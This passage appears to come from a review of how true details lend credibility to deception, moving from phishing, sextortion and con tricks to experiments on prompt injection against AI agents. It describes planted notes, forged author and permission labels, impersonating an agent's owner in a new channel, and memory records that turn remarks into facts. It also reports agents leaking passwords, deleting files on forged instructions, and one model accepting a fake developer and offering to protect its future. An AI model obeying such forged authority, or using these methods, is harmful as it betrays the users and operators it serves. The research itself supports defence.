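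The comparison by Czybik and colleagues probably overstates how much the personal details contributed. Most of the generic emails went to employees for whom the search had found no public information. Among employees with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group and the message. The emails also differed in subject. A generic email might ask for a password reset, while a personalized one might invite the recipient to a conference, which some people would find more appealing even without a personal detail.

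Choosing and using details well seems to have mattered more than having many of them. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on about 12% of the personalized emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only about 6%. Czybik and colleagues found that the model paraphrased long profiles more heavily, so its emails matched the facts about the person less closely. Employees with long profiles may also have been more cautious to begin with. A human researcher who used the same kind of public information and spent seven minutes on each person persuaded 24 out of 99 to click.

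In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which details help. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, employer, job title and duties, as well as a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the employer alone to everything the participants had provided. The participants, who knew that all the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

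Average ratings rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of responses that chose to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The two middle levels did not differ clearly from the lowest in how often responses chose the link. Emails that mentioned the colleague had the highest share, at 47.3%, but all of them were at the highest level, so this result can't be attributed to the colleague's name alone. Personal details may also have harmed employers by making reports less likely. Among responses that did not choose the link, the share that would report the email fell from 37% to 28%.

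Participants often rejected an email because a detail was wrong. One rejected a message that mentioned lesson plans because they didn't use any, and another rejected one that referred to an events team their employer didn't have. Of the 329 comments about how well an email fitted the person's work, a third were negative. Francia and colleagues did not deliberately insert mistakes, so this evidence comes from participants' own explanations. Still, it fits the asymmetry in the likelihood ratios, where a mistake can be a useful warning even when a correct detail is only weak evidence that an email is genuine.

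In all these emails, the sender chose the details, and recipients checked them against what they already knew. Contacting the colleague separately would have been a check that the sender could not have prepared for so easily.

### A real password in a false threat

In 2018, many people received emails that quoted a password they had actually used. The sender claimed to have hacked the recipient's computer and recorded them watching pornography, and demanded payment in Bitcoin. There was no recording. The security company NVISO found one such password, along with its owner's email address, in databases leaked from other services (*Sextortion Scam With Leaked Passwords Succeeds*, 2018). The Register's *Sextortion scum armed with leaked credentials are persistent pests* (2018) describes a variant that quoted only part of a real password.

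A U.S. Army warning describes a hypothetical recipient who believes the threat is genuine because they can't see how else the sender could have got their login details. Criminals trade and publish such details after data breaches, so the sender didn't need access to the recipient's computer.

How much a correct password should raise belief in the threat depends on how many bluffers could also quote it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 1,000 of these threats comes from someone who has really hacked the computer, and that a real hacker would always have the password. A recipient who assumes that only one bluffer in 1,000 could quote it will use a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and their belief in the threat will jump from 0.1% to 50%. But if half of all bluffers could quote it because they bought a list of leaked passwords, the correct ratio is 2, and belief should rise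 only to 0.2%. Both estimates use the same confirmed password and the same reasoning, and differ only in the assumed share of bluffers who could quote it.

A private detail can make this mistake worse. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found another version of the scam that used a phone number instead of a password. A password feels like stronger proof, but once it has leaked, bluffers may be able to get it as easily as a number in a directory.

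*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) traced the Bitcoin addresses in 4.3 million extortion emails and estimated that the scam had earned at least $1.3 million in 11 months. This total covers the whole operation, so it does not show whether people who saw a real password were more likely to pay.

The sender chose the password because it was true and specific, and the recipient could verify it instantly. But the email offered no way to check the claim that mattered, that a recording existed.

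### Cold reading and hot reading

A deceiver does not always need to know anything about the target. Schneier (2017), in *Spear Phishing Attacks*, reports an experiment in which Zinaida Benenson and colleagues sent more than 1,200 students a link to party pictures. Neither the pictures nor the sender existed, but 20% of those who received the link by email clicked it, as did 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook. When the researchers later asked why, 16% said they thought they might know the sender. These students supplied the true personal detail that the message lacked.

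Fortune-tellers depend on the same kind of help in *cold reading*, which means appearing to know a stranger by making statements that fit many people, watching how the person reacts, and building on whatever seems right. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how well such general statements work in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later gave them all the same description, much of it from an astrology book, while telling each student it was based on their own results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

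The description probably did fit the students, but they were wrong to treat the fit as evidence that Forer's test worked. A statement that is true of nearly everyone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it is about as likely to fit whether or not the test works.

In *"Cold Reading": How to Convince Strangers That You Know All About Them* (1977), the psychologist Ray Hyman stresses how hard clients work to make sense of what they hear. Hyman had read palms when he was young, and he came to believe in palmistry because his clients told him he was so accurate. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their palms were supposed to mean, and the readings were just as successful.

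In a cold reading, clients judge whether the reader's guesses are right, and they tend to judge generously. Suppose a reader makes 20 guesses, each with a 20% chance of fitting any given client. On average, about four will be right, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will be. A client who remembers only the hits can then report several facts that seem impressive. Clients also make the reader's vague statements specific by saying which aunt or illness the reader must have meant.

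In *hot reading*, the performer researches the target beforehand, so the details are both true and specific. In 1986 the magician James Randi exposed the American faith healer Peter Popoff, who seemed to receive the names and illnesses of people in his audience from God. Randi's team picked up radio transmissions in which Popoff's wife read him, through an earpiece, information she had collected from the audience before the show.

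Audience members could have checked these details and found them correct. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because the audience was wrong only about how Popoff knew the details. The extortion email works the same way. In both cases, a sceptical target needs to ask how else the person making the claim could have obtained the information.

### Payouts and staged evidence

Confidence tricksters can also let the victim test them. In *The Big Con* (1940), David Maurer, a linguist who interviewed American swindlers, described a scheme known as the wire. A swindler tells the victim that a corrupt telegraph official can delay the results of horse races, which would let them bet on a horse that has already won. The swindlers take the victim to a fake betting shop full of accomplices, let the victim win a modest bet, and pay out in real money. The victim then goes home to fetch a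 much larger sum, and loses it.

Swindlers called the victim's early win the *convincer*. It is better evidence than a name or a password in one respect, because it costs the deceiver money. But a swindler who pays ten victims $500 each and later takes $20,000 from only one of them still makes $15,000. Honest and dishonest schemes would therefore both pay the first small bet, so the payment does little to distinguish them. Fake investment sites exploit this today by letting customers withdraw a small amount before asking them for more.

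The money was real, but the swindlers had staged the win and designed the test that produced it. Asking to withdraw a large sum would be a harder test, because a dishonest scheme could not pay it and still profit. That test would work only if the victim had not yet handed over more than the scheme was paying out.

Other tricks stage the evidence without giving the victim anything. Frank Stajano, a computer scientist, and Paul Wilson, a presenter of the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, analysed the programme's scams in *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011). In three-card monte, passers-by watch other people bet on the position of a card and win. The winners are accomplices. Stajano and Wilson use the game to illustrate what they call the herd principle, that even suspicious people relax when everybody around them seems to be taking the same risk. The passers-by really do see one person hand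 cash to another, but they are mistaken about who those people are.

Fraudsters can impersonate a company's own staff on video calls. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) discusses a January 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which a finance employee joined a call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then authorized transfers of about HK$200 million ($25 million). The fraudsters had prerecorded the colleagues as deepfakes, which are artificial video and audio of real people.

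The colleagues were real, and their faces and voices were presumably familiar, but their presence on the call was staged. The employee also had to recognize them over a channel the fraudsters controlled. Leaving the call to telephone a colleague would have been a much better check. Ashraf suggests that interrupting a confidential meeting to do this would have seemed unprofessional, which is plausible but hard to establish from a single case.

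### Misleading with true statements

A deceiver doesn't need to make any false statements. *Paltering* means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has engine trouble. The seller knows that it often stalls, but replies that it started first time on a freezing morning last week. The reply is true and specific, and the buyer might be able to confirm it. The seller never states the target claim, that the engine is sound.

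*Artful Paltering* (2017), by Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues, found that the practice is common in negotiations and that many negotiators would rather palter than lie outright. People who had paltered tended to stress that their statements were true, while the people they had misled paid more attention to the false impression. Those who were misled considered paltering especially unethical when it answered a direct question.

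Paltering differs from the half-truths that Barchetti and colleagues tested because it contains no false statements. The car buyer could verify everything the seller said and still buy a car with a bad engine. To avoid that, the buyer would have to notice that the seller had answered a different question, then ask a mechanic the original one.

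## Does a correct detail make prompt injection more successful?

A few experiments have compared the same injection with and without a correct detail, and the detail helped the attacker slightly at most. In the largest experiment, a wrong detail reduced the attacker's success far more than a correct one increased it. Realistic phishing tests don't show how much the true parts of the emails contributed, although agents in those tests handed over passwords and customer lists to senders who described familiar work.

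### Right and wrong names

The most direct test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a software environment that gives an agent working tools and invented data in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The user asks for something ordinary, such as paying a bill, and the attacker uses an injection to request a different action, such as a transfer to another account. Pairing users' tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 cases. Code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the attacker's action took place. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which it did.

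The planted message was made to look like an important note from the user to the model. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the names in it and tested each version on GPT-4o. The baseline version referred only to "the user" and "the model". A year later, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on GPT-4o in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, using messages with instructions for a banking agent to email the user's personal data to the attacker.

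| Names in the message | Success rate, 2024 test | Success rate, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the 2024 test, including the correct user name barely changed the attack's success rate, but a wrong name halved it. Out of 629 cases, the attack succeeded in 288 with no names, 290 with the correct user name and 146 with a wrong one. The margin of error on the 47.7% figure is 3.9 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the small gains but can't plausibly explain a fall of more than 22 points.

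The agent's system prompt contained the user's name, so a message signed by somebody else contradicted something the agent had read. The baseline message already claimed the authority the attacker needed by saying it came from "the user", so the correct name may have added little. This would fit the asymmetry that Bayes' theorem predicts for a detail most senders get right. But GPT-4o may not have treated the wrong names as signs of fraud. It could have taken a note addressed to Claude, a rival company's model, as meant for someone else. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

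The wording of the message mattered far more than the names. Three blunter injections, which told the model to ignore its instructions or just listed the attacker's task, succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases. The important note succeeded in 45.8% of cases without naming anybody, so most of its advantage came from its false pretext.

The 2025 figures also show a higher success rate with correct names, but a wrong name made little difference. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that knowing both names can substantially increase an attack's success, but their sample looks too small to show this. They don't state how many cases each percentage is based on. Their main test combined 16 banking tasks with four versions of the attacker's request, which makes 64 cases, and most of the percentages are consistent with 63. If there were 63 cases, the attack succeeded 8 times with no names, 10 times with the correct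 user name and 7 times with a wrong one.

With so few cases, each rate would have a margin of error of about eight points. Even if a wrong name had halved the true success rate, as in 2024, the attack would still have succeeded seven or more times in about one experiment out of ten. Elsewhere in the paper, Alizadeh and colleagues report that the attack succeeded against GPT-4o without defences 7.8% of the time, less than half the 16.8% in the comparison of names. If both figures describe the same message, rerunning the test changed the result more than any name did.

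The attackers' goals may also explain part of the difference between the two tests. One of the four requests in the 2025 study asked only for the user's password, and GPT-4o never complied with it. If the comparison of names used the same mix of requests, a quarter of its attacks would have failed no matter who had signed the message.

### Details from an earlier conversation

A user's name is a weak anchor detail because it has nothing to do with the action the attacker wants. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested details more closely related to that action. The attacker can read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent but cannot change it, and plants one message that cites something from it. If an earlier transfer failed, for example, the message might present a payment to the attacker as the step needed to complete the transfer. The agent can find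 the failed transfer in the conversation, but the user never authorized the new payment.

Han and colleagues measured the detail and the persuasive wording separately in AgentDojo.

| | Default wording | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No detail from the conversation | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| True detail from the conversation | 29.5% | 44.6% |

The true detail added 4.9 points to the default message and 6.6 points to the rewritten one. Rewriting added 13.4 points without the detail and 15.1 with it. The two effects are nearly additive, so the detail made the persuasive wording only slightly more effective.

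These are the best figures available on a true detail that bears on the attacker's request, but Han and colleagues don't give the number of cases or a margin of error. If the cases were independent, it would take roughly 600 in each condition to distinguish a gain of 4.9 points from chance. The comparison also doesn't include an invented detail. A made-up failed transfer might have worked as well as the real one, which would mean the agents were responding to the story whether or not it was true.

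Some of their other results also suggest that how an attacker uses a detail matters more than the detail itself. Plain messages that cited one of the user's preferences succeeded against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12.5% of cases, while messages that used such a preference to make the request sound important succeeded in 56.2%. These percentages could come from as few as 16 cases, though.

Access to the conversation also gave ContextLure only a small advantage over ChatInject, an earlier attack that does not depend on the user's past conversations. Against the model Qwen3.5-27B, the full ContextLure attack succeeded in 33.8% of AgentDojo cases, ChatInject in 32.3%, and the benchmark's standard message in 20.3%.

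### Newer models and adapted attacks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist AgentDojo's important note far better. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the note against five models in 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They also tested attacks adapted to each agent, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text, guided only by how often each version had worked.

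| Model, with no added defence | Fixed message | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The fixed message succeeded against GPT-4o-mini more than eight times as often as against its successor, GPT-5.4-mini. It worked only once in 389 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progress has been uneven, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than GPT-4o-mini but resisted the message only slightly better. The adapted attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed message because Ma and colleagues required new text even where the original already worked well.

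Adaptation made the biggest difference when a filter protected the agent. PIGuard, a program that removes sentences resembling injected instructions, reduced the fixed message's success rate on GPT-4o-mini to zero, but the adapted attacks still succeeded in 28.0% of cases. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 66.7% to 43.9%.

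Ma and colleagues detail one of these successes, which closely resembles the invoice fraud. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contains an obvious message to the agent, and PIGuard deletes it. In the adapted attack, the planted text looks like part of the bill and states that the payment details have changed. PIGuard detects nothing that reads like a command, and the agent pays the attacker.

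The user's request to pay was real, and the agent found the new account in the file the user had named. The attacker only had to supply a false statement that fitted the task. But Ma and colleagues did not vary the true parts of the bill, so their result can't show that those parts persuaded the agent.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to work out. With no added defence, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 32.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task. The rate was 60.5% when the agent had to find details in outside material, such as the amount or recipient in a bill. It was 79.2% when the user let the outside material determine the action itself, though there were only 24 such cases.

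### Emails that look like ordinary work

In March 2026, OpenAI published an example of a realistic injection that outside researchers had reported in 2025 after testing it on ChatGPT. The injection was in an email that followed up on restructuring documents the recipient had supposedly mentioned at a meeting the previous Thursday. The email included some routine HR and finance tasks. It also stated that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, and directed the assistant to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system.

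The attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source about a new-employee process. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. The user's request probably helped the attacker, since it encouraged the agent to follow up whatever the emails mentioned. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the meeting had really happened, or report testing the same email without mentioning the meeting. The 50% is therefore the success rate of the whole email in one favourable situation. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of that try to extract private information from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses.

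The details were more clearly true in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a study by the data-security company Varonis. Its researchers built an email agent on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, and filled the agent's mailbox with invented but realistic company data. They ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with two sets of standing instructions. One covered only productivity, while the other added directions to beware of phishing and verify senders' identities.

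In the first simulation, an attacker posed as the team lead, Dan, and asked for access to an internal system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent cloud access keys, database passwords and login details. In the second, the attacker casually asked for that week's customer export for a presentation, and the agent sent the records of 247 companies. Both attacks succeeded under both sets of instructions.

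Within the simulated company, Dan's role and the customer export were real, but the sender was not Dan. In the first simulation, the agent had evidence of this because the email came from an outside Gmail account instead of Dan's company address. The attack still succeeded, whereas a wrong name had halved the success of AgentDojo's message.

The agent did better in the other two simulations, which depended less on workplace relationships. It refused to authorize a malicious app disguised as a timesheet service. It also immediately rejected a fake gift-card offer when its instructions warned about phishing. Without the warning, it opened the page and entered made-up login details before recognizing the fraud.

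The familiar context may not explain why some emails succeeded and others failed, because they also made different requests. The successful emails asked the agent to find information and reply, while the other two asked it to use a suspicious website, which may be easier to recognize as dangerous. Varonis did not send the same requests without Dan's name or the real business context, so the agent might have sent the passwords in response to any polite request. Varonis also doesn't report how many times it ran each simulation.

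An agent's standing instructions can also greatly affect how often it fails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates above 97% for email agents whose instructions had been optimized to make them vulnerable. A high failure rate in a phishing test may therefore be due more to the agent's instructions than to anything in the email.

Tan, Li and Zhao (*AgentPhishing*, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of familiar context. They gave six agents phishing emails from older public collections, and the agents caught every one. They then used each agent's responses to improve the instructions for writing new emails. Four of the six agents, including GPT-5.4, were much more vulnerable to the new emails, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little.

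Across 180 of the new emails, agents more often missed those that presented a request as part of work already under way, and more often caught those that relied on urgency or the sender's authority. These are only correlations, so Tan and colleagues also changed the writing instructions and generated new emails for two of the agents.

| Emails sent | GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 complied | Gemini 3.5 Flash caught | Gemini 3.5 Flash complied |
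|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 25% | 17% | 67% | 8% |
| Without the appeal to existing work | 58% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with batches of only 12 phishing emails, so GPT-5.4's fall from 17% to 0% would be a drop from two emails to none. The rise in the number of emails caught is more convincing, particularly in the last row. But that rise is somewhat at odds with Varonis' first simulation, in which an urgent request from a team lead succeeded against both models.

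The shared work in these emails was invented. In one example, the sender thanks the recipient for some test results and mentions a recent meeting before asking for an access token. The agent received only that email, so it could not check a calendar or earlier messages for the meeting. Participants in the study by Francia and colleagues could reject an email that got their work wrong because they knew what their work was. An agent without a record of its past work cannot catch the mistake, so an attacker can invent a shared history without knowing a real one.

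## Do agents accept knowledge or a familiar name as proof of identity?

Some agents do. In one small study, three of five models accepted technical knowledge as proof that a user had helped build them. In another, an agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's name. When the claimed authority was wholly invented, some models never obeyed it and others obeyed every time, but much of that difference comes from how researchers designed and scored their tests.

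### A quiz with no answer key

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Syed Ghazanfar Abbas and Dongyan Xu posed as a developer of each of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2). None accepted the claim alone. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write ten questions that could tell an original developer from an ordinary user. If a model agreed, they answered its questions and waited for its verdict. Their answers combined public facts about the model's family with detailed engineering explanations. They never supplied an employee record, a login or a cryptographic key.

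Claude declined to set a test because it had no authoritative record to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show only what the user knew, and it concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral returned "Verified". Qwen welcomed the user back to the development team and offered to help with the code. Llama also accepted the user as its developer and proposed that they work together to protect its future.

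A bank that asks for a customer's mother's maiden name compares the answer with one on file, but the models had no stored answers to compare. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation metrics, then judged the answers by whether they sounded like something a developer would know. It chose both the questions and the standard for a good answer, and it ruled on the user's identity using only evidence from that user.

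Abbas and Xu point out that harder questions would not fix this, since an impostor can get convincing answers from documentation, leaked material or another model. Passing is weak evidence of identity if impostors pass about as often as developers do. A real developer might even do worse, because they may not be free to discuss an undisclosed dataset.

The false verdicts apparently gave the user no extra access. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether verification changed what the user could see or do, both models said it did not, though this is only their own account of how they would behave. The evidence from Llama is more direct, because it refused when the researchers asked for server names, internal addresses and passwords. Llama did claim to see its own settings and the computers it ran on, but several of these claims did not match the Windows machine it was running on.

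The study covers only one model from each of five families and reports no repeat runs, so a second conversation with Qwen or Mistral might have ended differently. The conversations included true public facts about each model's family, but Abbas and Xu did not try the same quiz with invented answers. Mistral could not verify the answers about its private metrics, so confident, technical-sounding nonsense might have passed too.

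### The owner's name in a new channel

A name is easier to copy than technical knowledge. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. People mostly reached the agents through Discord, a chat service where users can change their display name but keep a permanent ID.

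One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the ID did not match Chris's and refused again.

Next, the researcher, still using the name "Chris", opened a private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also renamed Ash and changed who had administrative access to it.

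The anchor detail was true, since Ash's owner was called Chris. But the researcher had learned the name from Ash, and presumably anyone else could have learned it the same way by asking for something sensitive. The permanent ID would have been much better evidence because the researcher could not copy it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every channel.

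That fix works only if the software shows the model the sender's ID. Ash ran on OpenClaw, one of the systems that did not show it when Siu and colleagues examined them. Ash evidently could still see the ID, perhaps because it ran on a different version or because Discord messages carry more information.

This was one success after several failed attempts by other researchers to pass as the owner. The two channels also differed in more than one way. In the first, Ash had grown suspicious of this person and had earlier messages to compare the ID with. It had neither in the private channel. Nobody tried the private channel under an invented name, which would have shown how much the name "Chris" contributed. The agents also ran ordinary file commands for people with no connection to their owners, so some of the requests might have worked without the name.

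Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a similar trick for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. They rightly refused to believe him, but they checked by messaging the Discord account to ask whether Andy still controlled it. An impostor would also have said yes, so the reply was worthless as evidence. Doug did see the same flaw in the researcher's offer of other proof and objected that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof".

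### Forged labels

An attacker can also imitate the software that is supposed to verify who people are. Siu and colleagues tested this in SudoBench, their benchmark of permission decisions. The software around each model supplied genuine labels showing a document's author, whether the author was verified, and which actions were permitted. The researchers then put false labels inside the documents. The model's instructions said to ignore any author labels found there and any text claiming wider permissions.

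In 15 scenarios, the false label attributed an outsider's document to a verified colleague, while the genuine label above it marked the author as unverified. In another 15, a line in the document listed the requested action among those now permitted. The ten models took the forbidden action in 25 of 300 runs.

| Model | False author label, successes in 15 | False permission, successes in 15 |
|---|---|---|
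| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 |
| Each of six others | 0 | 0 |

The six models that never took the action were GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiMo v2.5 Pro.

The false author label contained a true detail, because the colleague it named did work at the simulated company. The permission was wholly invented, yet it succeeded about twice as often. This doesn't show that the colleague's name was useless, since the two forgeries appeared in different scenarios and made different claims. (A real colleague can also claim more authority than they have, which is a separate problem.)

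Even the total of 25 may overstate the forgeries' effect. In the main benchmark, where the same ten models saw only genuine labels, they took the forbidden action in about 8% of the scenarios that depended on the author and 17% of those that depended on permission. With the forgeries added, the rates were 5% and 11%. The forgery test used only a third of the scenarios, which may have been easier, so the lower rates don't show that the forgeries backfired, but they give no sign that the forgeries helped. Siu and colleagues conclude that false authority sways some models, and DeepSeek's nine failures out of 15 make that plausible. To confirm it, they would need to run those 15 scenarios on DeepSeek without the false line.

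### One invented authority, 46 endpoints

The largest test of invented authority first appeared in August 2026. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) set out to test 46 endpoints, which are models as a provider serves them under particular names, and obtained results for 45. Each agent's memory contained a forged official notice telling it to delete a project folder and another record telling it to keep the folder. The agent's system prompt did not forbid deletion, and the deletions were simulated. The notice contained no anchor detail about a real person or approval. Its authority was wholly invented, like that of fictitious institutions an attacker plants in search results.

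GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to delete the folder in all 150 of their trials. When the same instruction had no official heading, they tried in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials respectively. In more than 2,400 trials, Anthropic's models never obeyed the notice.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the effect seems to have come entirely from the heading. However, a later control experiment suggests that authority was often unnecessary. Leong replaced the notice with a casual request from a colleague who claimed no special role and said that the folder held only old scratch files. All ten endpoints tested complied, eight of them in all 150 trials. Six endpoints, including both Claude models, obeyed the casual request more often than the forged notice. The system prompt did not prohibit deletion, so helping the colleague was not necessarily a mistake. But a high success rate for a forged notice may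 mean only that the agent will act on almost anything it finds in its memory.

A false claim of permission had a clearer effect when the agent had been told not to delete. Leong gave three models read-only access and had a user request a deletion. When a memory record said that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini tried to delete in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. When a record of the same length instead gave a practical reason for the deletion, no model tried to delete. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore responding to the claim that the restriction no longer applied.

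### Why the rates vary so much

Leong's experiments also show how much a success rate depends on choices that have little to do with the attacker's claim.

| What changed | Tested on | Share of trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for counting deletions | 29 endpoints, averaged | 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2% |
| Official override or calm request | GPT-5.5 | 0% or 84.0% |
| Arrangement of the messages | GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% or 5.2% |
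| Arrangement of the messages | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.2% or 54.8% |
| Provider's system that answered | GPT-4.1 | 0.8% or 21.6% |

The three averages in the top row all come from the same 14,294 trials, which used 50 differently worded claims. The lowest figure counts only deletion attempts that named the protected folder. The middle figure also counts attempts to delete a parent folder, which on a real computer would normally delete the protected folder too. The highest counts all deletion attempts. Leong chose the strictest rule before collecting the data and the middle one afterwards, but the middle rule is closer to the harm a user would care about.

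Official language sometimes made the attack easier to recognize. GPT-5.5 ignored notices full of override commands but usually obeyed a calm request that claimed no authority. GPT-5.5 would have looked safe in a test that used only the notices.

The arrangement of the messages affected different models in opposite ways. When a user's message followed the forged record, GPT-4.1-mini was much less likely to delete, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much more likely, than when the record was the last thing the model received before it acted. However, the two arrangements also differed in format and in the wording of the final request.

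Stricter standing instructions probably lower the rates as well. With read-only access and an explicit ban on deletion, 15 models acted on newly written false claims in 1.8% of 7,500 trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions. This test also changed the wording of the claims, so the ban alone may not explain the low rate.

Results can also differ between tests of the same named model. Providers may run different versions under one name, and GPT-4.1 behaved very differently on two providers under otherwise matching conditions. GPT-5.4 obeyed a forged notice every time in July and never in August, but Leong had changed the script and wording between the two tests.

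Scoring errors caused the most serious problem. The August version of the paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini nearly always recognized the authority claim as fabricated and then deleted the files anyway. Leong withdrew this interpretation in October. The original score came from a keyword search, which also matched statements that there was *no* sign of fabrication. When the experiment was repeated, two other models read the 150 responses. One judged that a single response had called the claim fabricated, and the other found none. GPT-4.1-mini had mostly analysed the claim, found it plausible and gone ahead with the deletion.

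### What zero successes can show

Zero successes in 15 runs rules out a very high success rate, but the true rate could still be high enough to worry about. Siu and colleagues note that the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a forgery works with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails 15 times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is 18.1%.

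A forgery that works one time in 20 would produce zero successes in 15 runs about 46% of the time. An attacker who sent it to 20 such agents would have a 64% chance of fooling at least one. With 150 independent runs and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate would fall to about 2%.

More runs of the same test would provide little evidence about other attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every forged notice in Leong's sweep, but it tried to delete files in 69.3% of trials when the instruction appeared as one item in an ordinary list of tasks. Siu and colleagues describe their forgeries as the simplest kind and expect more elaborate ones to succeed more often.

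A model can also score zero because it is reluctant to act at all. GPT-5.4 followed none of the forged labels in SudoBench, but in the main benchmark it completed only a third of the requests it should have carried out. Leong found that in one arrangement of the messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 properly authorized deletions, so its failure to carry out forged ones doesn't show whether it can recognize a forgery. A useful test includes genuine requests as well as false ones.

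### How a passing remark becomes a record

An agent may also encounter a false claim about someone's role long after it was made. Many agents keep a long-term memory by having a language model extract facts from past conversations. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied how this process changes unverified remarks. In one test, a user complaining about a coffee machine mentioned that Alice had become an administrator the previous Friday. A memory product called mem0 stored this as a statement that Alice had been promoted around 19 June 2026, with no indication that it came from a passing comment.

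Mem0 and LangMem, a similar product, did this with all five versions of the remark that Kwon tried. A simpler system that stored each message word for word did not.

Kwon then gave mem0's records to an agent that decided who could open which files. Alice had the lowest clearance and the promotion was invented, but all five models tested granted every request that an administrator's clearance would have allowed.

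A detail that used to be true caused the same problem even though nobody lied. In another set of conversations, Alice had become an administrator but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned that loss, both products updated their records and the agent granted nothing it shouldn't have. When she lost the role outside the conversation, both products kept the old promotion on record, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. There were only 16 requests for each product, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided all of them.

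Kwon placed differently worded claims directly in the prompt to find out what the agents were responding to. A flat statement that Alice was an administrator led all five models to grant everything the false role allowed. Attributing the statement to an official "system of record" changed nothing, and attributing it to a user made a substantial difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding "probably" eliminated wrongful grants by the two Claude models and cut them by roughly half or more for the other three. But a claim with "reportedly" was as effective as a flat statement on four of the five. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than where it came from.

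The evidence that memory products remove doubt is weaker than Kwon suggests. The paper describes the original remarks as hedged, but all five state the promotion as a fact, though they are casual and unverified. A smaller test of another product, Zep, used uncertain remarks. Zep turned a rumour of a promotion into a plain statement in 11 of 12 cases, but never when the speaker had said "probably".

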